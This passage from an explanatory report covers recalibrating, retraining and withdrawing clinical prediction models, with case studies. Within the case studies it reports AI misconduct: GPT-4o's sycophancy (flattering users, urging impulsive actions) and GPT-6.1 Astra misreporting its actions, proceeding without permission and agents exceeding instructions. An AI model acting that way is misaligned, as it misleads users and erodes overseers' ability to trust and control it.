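In the strict sense, recalibration means using a formula to convert a model's old probabilities into new ones. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, seems to use the word more loosely, to mean readjusting a system, and lists it with surveillance and equity audits as upkeep that hospitals rarely fund. Only the loose sense applies to most chatbots, because they give no probability to correct. For example, Anthropic recalibrated Claude Code in this loose sense when it removed a harmful instruction from the product's prompt.

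The standard formula is the line that the hospital already uses to check calibration, now applied as a correction:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the old prediction and p′ the new one. The simplest update fixes b at 1 and changes only the intercept a. A quick estimate compares the observed risk with the mean prediction:

a ≈ logit(0.15) − logit(0.10) = −1.735 + 2.197 ≈ 0.46

For a patient whom the model scored at 20 per cent:

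logit(p′) = −1.386 + 0.46 ≈ −0.92, so p′ = 1 / (1 + e^0.92) ≈ 28%

Adding 0.46 on this scale multiplies every patient's odds by about 1.6.

The estimate is rough because it treats all patients as if they had the average risk. The hospital's patients fall into four bands with average predictions of 2, 10, 20 and 35 per cent, and a shift of 0.46 would raise the overall mean to only 14.2 per cent. In practice a statistician fits the intercept. *A Return-to-Work Prognostic Model for Orthopaedic Trauma Patients (WORRK)* describes the usual method, a logistic regression on recent patients in which the old prediction enters with its slope fixed at 1 and only the intercept is estimated. The fitted intercept makes the total number of predicted events equal the number observed. For the hospital it is about 0.54, which raises a patient's predicted risk from 20 per cent to 30. With one month of data,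 the intercept could lie anywhere from 0.35 to 0.73, which puts that patient's risk between 26 and 34 per cent.

Estimating both a and b corrects predictions that are too extreme or too cautious. With a = 0 and b = 0.8, a prediction of 2 per cent rises to 4.3 and one of 90 per cent falls to 85. In a logistic regression model, this amounts to multiplying all the coefficients by the same number.

Two other methods are common. *Isotonic regression* replaces the straight line with a series of steps that never fall as the old prediction rises. If 12 per cent of one group deteriorate but only 10 per cent of the group with the next higher predictions do, the method merges the two (at 11 per cent, if they are the same size). It can correct irregular errors but needs more data. *Temperature scaling* divides the logits by a single number T, so for a yes-or-no outcome it is the formula above with a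 = 0 and b = 1/T. It leaves a prediction of 50 per cent unchanged, so it cannot raise every patient's predicted risk, which the hospital needs to do. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes temperature scaling as a variant of Platt scaling, which fits both a and b to a classifier's scores and suits small datasets.

### What recalibration leaves unchanged

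The logit function always increases. If patient i had a higher score than patient j, and b is positive, then:

a + b × logit(p_i) > a + b × logit(p_j)

So every pair of patients keeps its order, and the AUC stays the same, though isotonic regression can change it slightly because it can give patients with different scores the same risk. If a model ranks patients at random, the best possible recalibration gives everyone a risk of 15 per cent. Those predictions would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a nurse choose whom to visit.

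In a similar real update, *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* corrected a model for lung surgery by moving its intercept from −2.465 to −3.119. The AUC was 0.694 before and 0.695 after, presumably because of rounding. The researchers concluded that updating was less meaningful for another model, which ranked patients least accurately.

The hospital therefore needs to know which patients account for the extra 50 deteriorations. The table shows two possible causes. One raises every patient's odds of deteriorating by the same factor. The other is a severe version of the infection described earlier, which affects only patients the model rates as low risk.

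| Old prediction | Patients | Prediction after intercept update | Observed, general rise | Observed, infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 12% |
| 10% | 250 | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| 20% | 150 | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 35% | 100 | 48% | 48% | 35% |
| Total events | | 150 | 150 | 150 |

After a general rise, the intercept update corrects the predicted risk for every group. After the infection, it corrects the total but gives every group the wrong risk, including the three groups whose predictions had been correct. The AUC, calculated from these four bands, stays at 0.79 after the general rise but falls to 0.61 after the infection. No formula applied to the old scores can bring it back to 0.79, because the scores contain no information about who is infected. The model needs a new input, such as a test result.

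Recalibration may also make no difference to the nurses, depending on where the hospital sets its alert cut-off, which is currently close to a predicted risk of 15 per cent. If the hospital keeps that cut-off after the update, every patient whose old score was above about 9 per cent triggers an alert. If it raises the cut-off to about 23 per cent, the same patients trigger alerts as before. Keeping the cut-off makes sense if the hospital judged that a 15 per cent risk deserves a visit, while raising it makes sense if the hospital chose 15 per cent because nurses could handle 244 alerts a month.

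### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

Statisticians arrange the possible updates as a ladder, from changing one number to building a new model.

| Update | What it estimates afresh | Fault it suits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No decline |
| Intercept | One number | Predictions too high or too low for everyone |
| Intercept and slope | Two numbers | Predictions also too extreme or too cautious |
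| Revision | The effects of some inputs | A few inputs have changed their meaning |
| Refitting | The effects of all inputs | The relationship between cases and outcomes has changed |
| New model | The choice of inputs as well | The old inputs lack necessary information |

Simpler repairs are often enough because many models still rank cases well after their probabilities drift. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) is the nine-year study of seven models mentioned earlier, by Sharon Davis and others. They built the models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven came to overpredict kidney injury, and the overprediction was strongly linked to changes in how common the injury was. It grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural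 network. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* adds that the injury rate fell from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent while the AUC stayed near 0.75. It also describes a larger drift in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In 2001 EuroSCORE predicted 5.6 per cent mortality in Great Britain and Ireland, and 4.1 per cent of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6 per cent and 2.8 per cent died, so an ordinary surgical unit would have looked excellent when compared with its predictions.

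Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test that recommends the simplest update that is about as accurate as the more complex ones. In simulations, it generally recommended no update when nothing had changed, no update or a modest recalibration when the mix of patients had changed, an intercept correction when the outcome had become more or less common, and refitting when the relationship between inputs and outcome had changed. Models updated as recommended were calibrated at least as well as those given more complex updates. On real veterans' data, the test erred towards caution when it had few patients to learn from, choosing simpler updates than later results suggested were ideal.

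Refitting a model with few outcomes can make its predictions worse. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, used data from 2010 to 2015 to simulate different ways of updating a model every quarter. The model predicted death within a year of a lung transplant. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths, and refitting meant estimating 15 parameters, with about four deaths per parameter.

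| Quarterly update | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

A slope of 0.02 means that the refitted model's confident predictions had almost no relation to what happened. (The AUCs in the other rows differ slightly because the calculation pools patients from quarters with different corrections.) When the researchers refitted the model on eight quarters of data at a time, its Brier score matched the recalibrated model's but was never better. The recalibrated model was still weak, since an AUC of 0.6 is not far above chance.

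Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, varied the amount of new data used to update a score. They built the score on a 2015 survey of US school students and applied it to four later surveys. With 250 new answers, including only about 19 to 27 reported attempts, intercept recalibration beat refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04 compared with leaving the score unchanged. With 1,000 answers, the intercept update met their standard for close calibration in 76 to 88 per cent of repetitions, and with 2,000 in at least 92 per cent. The score classified attempts that students had already reported rather than predicting later ones, so a hospital may need a different amount of data.

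Refitting a model is sometimes better than recalibrating it. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a statistical test supported refitting over recalibration in both datasets. But in the data from a later period, recalibrating the intercept and slope improved the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.158, and refitting improved it only to 0.157. Adding a new blood measurement and allowing more flexible effects lowered it to 0.150.

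### How often to retrain

Retraining means fitting a model again on newer data, and some operators do it on a fixed schedule. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts from triage information whether a child will need a bed. They compared nine retraining schedules, from weekly to every three years, with never retraining. Their data covered 409,307 visits to the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. They trained the original model on the first year of visits, then replayed the next five years in order, testing each version only on patients who came after its training period.

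| Five-year result | Retrained weekly | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.034 | 0.321 |
| AUC | 0.843 | 0.822 |
| Average daily error, in beds | 2.6 | 7.7 |

The last row compares the sum of the day's predicted probabilities with the number of children admitted, about 38 on an average day. A bed manager would notice the difference between the models even though their Brier scores look close, especially in 2024, when the untouched model was wrong by 10.6 beds a day and the one retrained weekly by 1.8. Monthly retraining gave an average error of 2.7 beds with a quarter of the computing. Williams and colleagues call it non-inferior to weekly retraining, but they only tested for a difference and found none, which is weaker evidence than a non-inferiority test would provide.

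The experiment did not test recalibration, so we cannot tell how much of the gain needed retraining. An intercept of 0.321 suggests that a one-number correction would have removed a good part of the bed error. It would not have reversed the fall in the untouched model's AUC from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, whereas the weekly model's AUC reached 0.838. Retraining every two years gave slightly smaller bed errors than retraining every year, probably because of when the retraining dates fell in relation to the pandemic. The data come from a single hospital, and no doctor or bed manager acted on the predictions.

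Perth's good results with frequent retraining are compatible with the poor ones for lung transplants, because the children's hospital admits over 260 emergency patients a week, while the transplant registry recorded 60 deaths a quarter. Scheduled updating is riskier for an operator with few outcomes. In the 2021 school survey, where the old score was still well calibrated, Ma and colleagues found that updating mainly added noise. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports the same from a simulation without drift, in which the updated models were further from perfect calibration than the model left unchanged.

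The alternative is to update a model when a monitor raises an alarm. *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* (Davis, 2019) describes a single procedure in which a drift detector triggers the update and helps to choose the data for it, and a test then selects the update method. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a later trial of this approach on a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, the approach retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, and the model was better calibrated than one retrained every year.

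### How retraining can go wrong

The most awkward risk is that the model learns from outcomes it has influenced. In the earlier example, nurses came to trust the alerts and prevented 32 deteriorations a month, so 68 patients deteriorated instead of the predicted 100. If the hospital updated the intercept on those records, a patient's predicted risk of 20 per cent would drop to about 14 per cent, just below the cut-off. The nurses would get no alert, and the deteriorations they used to prevent would return. Davis, Walsh and Matheny describe this as "updating away useful signals". Retraining has the same problem, and the distortion is harder to inspect because it spreads over all the inputs. The methods for untreated patients described earlier can also help, under the same assumptions.

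Guan and colleagues warn that retraining can also cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model learning from new data loses what it had learned about older cases, including rare diseases that will turn up again. Keeping all the old data in the training set reduces this risk, but Feng and colleagues note that the model may then adapt too slowly. They suggest replaying the updates on past records to see how much old data to keep.

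A retrained model is also a different model, so the hospital's baseline of 64 per cent no longer applies. For comparison, the hospital can keep running the launch version silently on current patients. If both versions do badly, the patients have probably become harder to predict, but if only the new one does, the update caused the problem.

### Testing and releasing a repair

The hospital should test both versions on the same patients, using none whose data went into the repair. Suppose it sets both versions to send the same number of alerts. Of 150 patients who deteriorate, the current version catches 92 and the retrained version catches 104. If each version had been tested on a different group of patients, a gap that size could easily be chance. Because the patients are the same, the hospital can look only at those on whom the versions disagree. The retrained version catches 18 that the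 current one misses, and misses 6 that the current one catches. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

The hospital should look more closely at the six lost patients before releasing the new version. If all of them speak little English, the hospital has improved the average by moving the harm to one group. It should also check that the new version runs correctly in the live record system, since a repair can fail there after passing tests on saved data.

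A regulated manufacturer may need permission for the change, unless an approved change plan already covers it. The hospital can then release the new version in stages, keep the old one ready for a rollback and restart its monitors with a new baseline. It also has to tell the people who read the scores about the change, because a doctor who saw 20 per cent yesterday and 30 per cent today may think the patient has become sicker. Davis, Walsh and Matheny mention a surgical risk calculator that displays a banner about recent updates, warns users to expect different predictions and asks them to report concerns.

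### Mitigations that leave the model alone

While the hospital investigates, it can change how people use the output, most quickly by lowering the cut-off for alerts. After the general rise in risk, the 244 alerts catch about 92 of the 150 patients who deteriorate. Lowering the cut-off from about 15 to 5 per cent on the old scale would produce 500 alerts and catch 133. Each additional patient caught would require about six more alerts, a workload that staff may accept for a month but find exhausting over a year. The same change would be far less effective in the infection example, because most of the missed patients have scores below 5 per cent.

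Restricting a system's use is a suitable repair when staff can identify where it fails. Vanderbilt could have gone back to using VSAIL only for the patients it had covered in the first year. If staff can recognise the symptoms of the infection, the hospital could switch off the scores for patients who have them and have doctors assess those patients in the ordinary way.

Human review is the most flexible mitigation but also the easiest to overrate. At five minutes each, checking all 756 patients without an alert would take 63 hours a month. Checking only those with scores from 5 per cent up to the cut-off would take about 21 hours, and that group contains 41 of the 58 patients the alerts miss after a general rise. Either check helps only if the reviewer notices what the model missed. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, gives reasons to doubt this, including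 over-reliance on a system's suggestions, reduced scrutiny and alert fatigue. To limit the first two, the hospital should hide the score until the nurse has made a judgement. It should also record how many patients the review catches, to find out whether the mitigation works.

For a purchased model, such measures may be all the hospital can do by itself. Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that licences may forbid customers to recalibrate or retrain a proprietary model, and that poor documentation of how the vendor trained it can rule out other updates. The hospital can report the decline and wait for a new release. Some hospitals that found drift in such tools had to switch them off.

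## Withdrawing a system

Switching a system off can mean silencing its alerts for an afternoon, retiring it permanently, or something in between. These options differ in how easy they are to reverse and in what the organisation must have ready. NIST's *Manage*, the companion to its *Measure* page, lists several reasons to deactivate a system, including risks that exceed the organisation's tolerance and dangers that staff foresee but can't mitigate in time.

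| Decision | When it fits | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Harm is possible now and the cause is unknown | A fallback process, someone on duty with authority to stop the system, criteria for restarting |
| Rollback | An update caused the decline | An earlier version that still runs on current data |
| Restriction | The fault affects cases that staff can recognise | A way to switch the system off for those cases only, and a fallback for them |
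| Permanent retirement | Repair is impossible or not worth the cost, or the need has passed | A replacement or a decision to do without one, saved records, a list of other systems that use the outputs |

A fallback process is what staff do without the system. Suppose that before the hospital had its model, nurses worked out a simple score by hand from each patient's pulse, blood pressure and breathing. After two years of automatic alerts, many nurses may never have done this, so the hospital can't count on the fallback unless staff practise it.

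Rolling back to an earlier version fixes a fault only if an update introduced it, and the old version may fail for a new reason. For example, if the laboratory has since changed how it reports results, the old version may not be able to read them.

Retiring a model can disrupt systems that depend on it. For example, a bed-planning program that reads the model's scores will stop working when the model does. NIST therefore advises organisations to work out the upstream and downstream consequences first. It also advises them to preserve materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review, so they should archive a retired model.

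A committee that meets monthly is too slow to order a pause, so someone on each shift needs that authority. But a mistaken pause also does harm. The hospital's model catches 64 deteriorations a month, and nurses who trust the alerts prevent half of them, so each day without alerts leads to about one preventable deterioration. The hospital could let the duty manager pause the alerts for 48 hours, after which the committee must confirm the pause or end it. Meanwhile, the model should keep computing scores without showing them to anyone, because alerts won't distort the outcomes from those days.

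### A stop rule based on net benefit

A stop rule fixes in advance the result that will end a system's use. The AUC is a poor basis for one, because no particular AUC marks the point at which a model stops being worth having. Net benefit does have such a point. It adds up correct alerts and subtracts false ones at an exchange rate that clinicians choose:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

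TP is the number of correct alerts, FP is the number of false alerts and n is the number of patients. The action threshold p_t is the lowest risk at which a nurse's visit is worthwhile. At a threshold of 20 per cent, clinicians accept four needless visits for each useful one, so a false alert counts a quarter as much as a correct one (0.20/0.80 = 0.25). A ward with no alerts scores zero because TP and FP are both zero.

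Suppose the hospital's clinicians settle on 20 per cent. (Alerts currently start at a predicted risk of about 15 per cent, so the rule is a little stricter than the cut-off.) In the launch month the model scores:

0.064 − 0.180 × 0.25 = 0.064 − 0.045 = 0.019

That is equivalent to 19 correct alerts per 1,000 patients with no false alerts. The table applies the formula to other months from earlier sections and to a new month in which the model detects only 60 of 150 deteriorations and sends 340 false alerts.

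| Month | Correct alerts | False alerts | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 64 | 180 | 0.019 |
| Month 9, after the CUSUM alarm | 57 | 180 | 0.012 |
| General rise in risk, before recalibration | 92 | 152 | 0.054 |
| Model fails | 60 | 340 | −0.025 |
| Model as good as at launch, but nurses prevent half of the deteriorations it flags | 32 | 212 | −0.021 |

In month 9 the model's net benefit was still above zero, which supports the decision to leave its alerts on. A model that urgently needs recalibration can still be much better than no model. After the general rise in risk, this model's probabilities were too low, but its net benefit nearly tripled because more patients needed a visit.

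Using the failing model is worse than having no alerts. At four false alerts for each correct one, 60 correct alerts justify 240 false ones, but the nurses are getting 340. Recalibration can't fix this, because the model flags 40 per cent of the patients who deteriorate (60 of 150) and 40 per cent of those who don't (340 of 850), which is no better than choosing patients at random. If the scores rank patients no better at other cut-offs, recalibrating them gives every patient the average risk of 15 per cent. That is below the threshold, so nobody gets an alert, which has the same effect as switching the model off.

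The last row shows that the stop rule, like the monitors described earlier, needs outcomes corrected for treatment.

Net benefit is above zero exactly when the positive predictive value exceeds p_t, so staff can apply the rule without the formula. At launch 26 per cent of alerts were correct, and in the failing month 15 per cent were, so the verdict depends on the threshold. For a clinician who would visit patients at a 10 per cent risk, the failing model has a positive net benefit, but visiting every patient has a higher one, so at low thresholds the model has to beat that policy too. Because opinions on the right threshold differ, researchers often calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds. This is called decision curve analysis, and *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers* uses it.

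Because of chance, one month's score at launch is uncertain by about 0.017 either way. If the hospital stopped the model whenever a monthly score fell below zero, a model as good as at launch would have roughly a one-in-six chance each year of being stopped by mistake. Requiring the whole 95 per cent interval to lie below zero makes such a mistake very unlikely, and would still catch the failing model in its first month about four times in five. But a model only slightly worse than useless, with a true score of −0.005, could stay in use for about two years before there was enough data to remove it under this rule.

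### What the rule leaves out

Violations of people's rights should not be weighed against a system's benefits. If a bank's model gave applicants worse terms because of their religion, its correct predictions would not make that acceptable, and the bank might have a legal duty to stop using the model however well it performed in tests.

The rule also leaves out who bears the harm. In an earlier example, sensitivity fell to 34 per cent for patients who speak little English and rose to 67 per cent for everyone else. The overall net benefit stays at 0.019, but for the smaller group it is 0.034 − 0.045 = −0.011. If the hospital followed the rule literally, it would switch off the alerts for that group alone, leaving the patients whom the model already serves worst without any warnings. Sending an interpreter on the rounds might be better.

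Comparing the model with zero is also appropriate only if the hospital has no other method to use. If the nurses' handwritten score catches 50 of 100 deteriorations with 140 false alerts, the formula gives it 0.015, and the model should be compared with that figure instead. In month 9 the model scored 0.012. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the example shows that a model can be better than nothing and still be no better than the method it replaced. However, at three minutes per patient, the handwritten score would take 50 hours of nursing time a month, which the formula doesn't include.

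### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot has no correct and false alerts to count, so the decision to withdraw it rests on a looser mix of tests and opinions. OpenAI has described one such decision in detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

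OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talked to it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy either, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the good results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as wrong.

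The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. The update added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings to measure success. A model trained on approval ratings will probably score well on them, whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI also thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Tests of each change alone could not have detected this combined effect.

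OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The earlier version was back in service about five days after the release began.

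The rollback took only a few days, and it depended on having a usable earlier version. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the release still reached a great many of them. Spreading the release over two weeks would have exposed fewer people while the same complaints came in.

OpenAI's accounts do not separate what its own monitoring found from what users told it. In its first statement, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this", so complaints evidently contributed. Since no test for sycophancy existed, a stop rule based on OpenAI's metrics would not have triggered, however strict its limits.

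Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, and to act on testers' judgement even when A/B results look good. The last promise is sensible but hard for an outsider to check. A tester's feeling that something is wrong can be traced only if someone records it before the decision, along with the reason for following or overruling it.

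### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was at one point paused quickly after complaints, but it was replaced very slowly after bad test results.

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' impression against the records of four health systems. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 per cent three weeks before the first covid-19 case to 21 per cent three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43 per cent, although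 the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients.

So the nurses were right about the volume of alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the additional alerts were accurate. Many of them may have been, because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards. Michigan's decision was still defensible, since nurses who are short of time can use only a limited number of alerts, even accurate ones.

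In 2021, Michigan researchers published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, a test of its accuracy by people other than its developer. The university's account, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, attributes the researchers' disagreement with Epic partly to how each defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Results have also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

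In a further test, the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect an infection. An alert about such a patient counts as correct when net benefit is calculated, even though it doesn't tell the doctor anything new.

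The model stayed in use despite these findings and the pause. Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied its introduction at four health systems, including Michigan, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. All four used the first version for alerts until the switch. Michigan had therefore turned the first version back on at some point after the 2020 pause, and used it until about November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their validation.

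The new version was better everywhere. The researchers kept the old one running silently, so they could compare both on the same 227,091 hospital visits.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at a cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

With the invented hospital's threshold of 20 per cent, the first version would fail the stop rule at all four systems, and the second would fail at Michigan, where 13 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. But a quick check for sepsis is a small burden compared with a missed case, so clinicians could reasonably accept a threshold of 5 per cent, which both versions would meet at every system. Counting alerts instead of patients also changes the result. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours,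 staff using the second version would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one, and the version would fall short of even the 5 per cent threshold.

Epic told the researchers that in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. One reason may be that they had no fallback. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions without alerts to get a cleaner comparison, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. These four health systems stopped using the first version because a replacement became available. The outside tests had probably helped to bring about the replacement, since Epic designed it to address earlier criticisms of its methods.

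### Retirements at UW Health

A well-run monitoring programme can retire systems that are working well. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, describe a committee that oversees clinical AI at University of Wisconsin Health. The committee sets up a subcommittee for each application, which keeps meeting after release to review the application's performance. Liao and colleagues report ten deployments, two retirements and one model that the committee rejected before use because it performed poorly.

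Neither system was retired for poor performance. Liao and colleagues use "retirement" only for systems that are no longer needed, and explicitly distinguish it from removal because of errors. One of their successful applications predicted which days would be busy in an emergency department, so that managers could call in another doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital increased its regular staffing and stopped needing the extra shift. The model could have kept predicting busy days accurately, so someone had to check whether its predictions still affected a decision, which monitoring its accuracy would not have shown.

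Liao and colleagues also count replacing older versions with better ones as proof that monitoring works. These replacements are reasonable evidence that the subcommittees compare versions, but Liao and colleagues give no figures for how far any old version had declined. They also admit that the committee may not notice AI built into a larger product, and then nobody can retire it.

### Withdrawals in 2026

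An organisation can also withdraw a system before it reaches production. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to proceed without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

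News organisations describe this decision differently. Zeff writes that OpenAI is scrapping the release, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls it a delay and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) says the company has chosen not to release the model. Retirement before release seems the best description, since Zeff also reports that OpenAI will focus on the safety of later models.

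Here OpenAI's researchers found the problem through testing, and the company acted before any customer could complain. In April 2025 it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, so the Astra decision fits the promise it made after the GPT-4o rollback. Other pressures may have contributed. NPR notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a week after OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models because agents had exceeded their instructions. Outsiders can't tell from the statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" whether OpenAI had set that bar beforehand.

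In an earlier case, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level, a written threshold in the company's safety framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It then released the model in September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations.

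By contrast, companies have released consumer features and removed them soon after. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, reports that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day and a photo tool on Meta's Instagram lasted a week, and attributes the removals to a public backlash. Monthly testing would have been too slow to prompt either removal.

### Tests, complaints and removal

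These cases suggest that testing leads to removal mainly for systems not yet in use, such as GPT-6.1 Astra and the model that UW Health turned down. For systems already in use, complaints were the more common trigger. Nurses prompted the pause in Michigan, users helped prompt the GPT-4o rollback, and users noticed the faults described earlier in Anthropic's products before the company's tests detected them. In these cases, no scheduled test of a system in production led directly to its removal for poor performance, though UW Health's replacement of older versions comes closest.

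The Epic model is harder to reconcile with the idea that testing leads to withdrawal, because its alerts continued for years despite bad test results. That may have been reasonable for hospitals with no good fallback, but it means a documented failure is not enough to get a system removed.

Cases like these are a biased sample, though. Journalists write about failures the public noticed, and a hospital that quietly replaces a model after a routine test doesn't make the news. Studies that follow many systems are a better guide to how often each route leads to removal.

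Complaints are also a poor substitute for testing because staff can notice false alerts but not missing ones. In the hospital's failing month, they would notice false alerts rising from 180 to 340, but the fall in sensitivity from 64 to 40 per cent would appear only in the outcome records. If the model had instead failed by sending hardly any alerts, complaints would probably have fallen as more patients went unnoticed.

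The hospital can use both complaints and outcome records. If it logs nurses' complaints, works out how many it receives in an ordinary week and decides in advance how many will trigger a pause, it can respond to problems within days. The outcome records can then help it decide whether to end the pause or retire the model.

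## How much monitoring is done, and whether it changes decisions

Surveys and larger collections of cases give a better idea of how many organisations monitor their systems, and why they stop using one, than individual withdrawals do. Most of this evidence comes from American medicine. Rao and colleagues also drew on other sectors, but did not count how many organisations monitor their systems.

### What hospitals report

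*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey of US hospitals from April to September 2024. About 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records. The table shows how these 1,587 hospitals said they checked their models. The last column is the remainder after the other answers.

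| Type of check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | about 3% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | about 5% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% | about 3% |

These figures look high, but the last question is broad. A hospital that checked a model only once, a month after introducing it, could truthfully answer yes. The survey doesn't show whether any hospital had a baseline or a threshold for acting on the results.

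Only 51 per cent of hospitals responded to the survey. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and other recorded characteristics, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't respond because they had little monitoring to report.

The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. In the 18 per cent of responses where that person didn't know whether anyone monitored the models, any results probably aren't reaching the people who could switch the models off. A less worrying explanation is that another department does the monitoring. Only 41 per cent of hospitals named IT staff among those responsible for evaluating predictive AI, while 66 per cent named a special committee.

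*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives almost identical figures, with 58.1 per cent of hospitals monitoring after introduction. It almost certainly draws on the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation. Both sources show an improvement over one year. The share of hospitals that checked all or most models for accuracy rose from 63 to 71 per cent, and the share that checked for bias rose from about 44 to 57 per cent. The 2023 survey had no question about monitoring after introduction, so it can't show whether that also increased.

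Since then, hospitals have acquired many more systems that are hard to monitor. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32 per cent in 2024. The most common use, at 73 per cent, was software that writes clinical notes from recordings of consultations. About a third of hospitals had a chatbot for patients. Clinical notes are harder to check than predictions of deterioration, which can be wrong only by raising a false alarm or missing a case. A note can leave out an allergy or invent a symptom, and somebody has to read it against the recording to find out. The 2024 figures don't cover how many hospitals do this.

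### What studies and approval documents report

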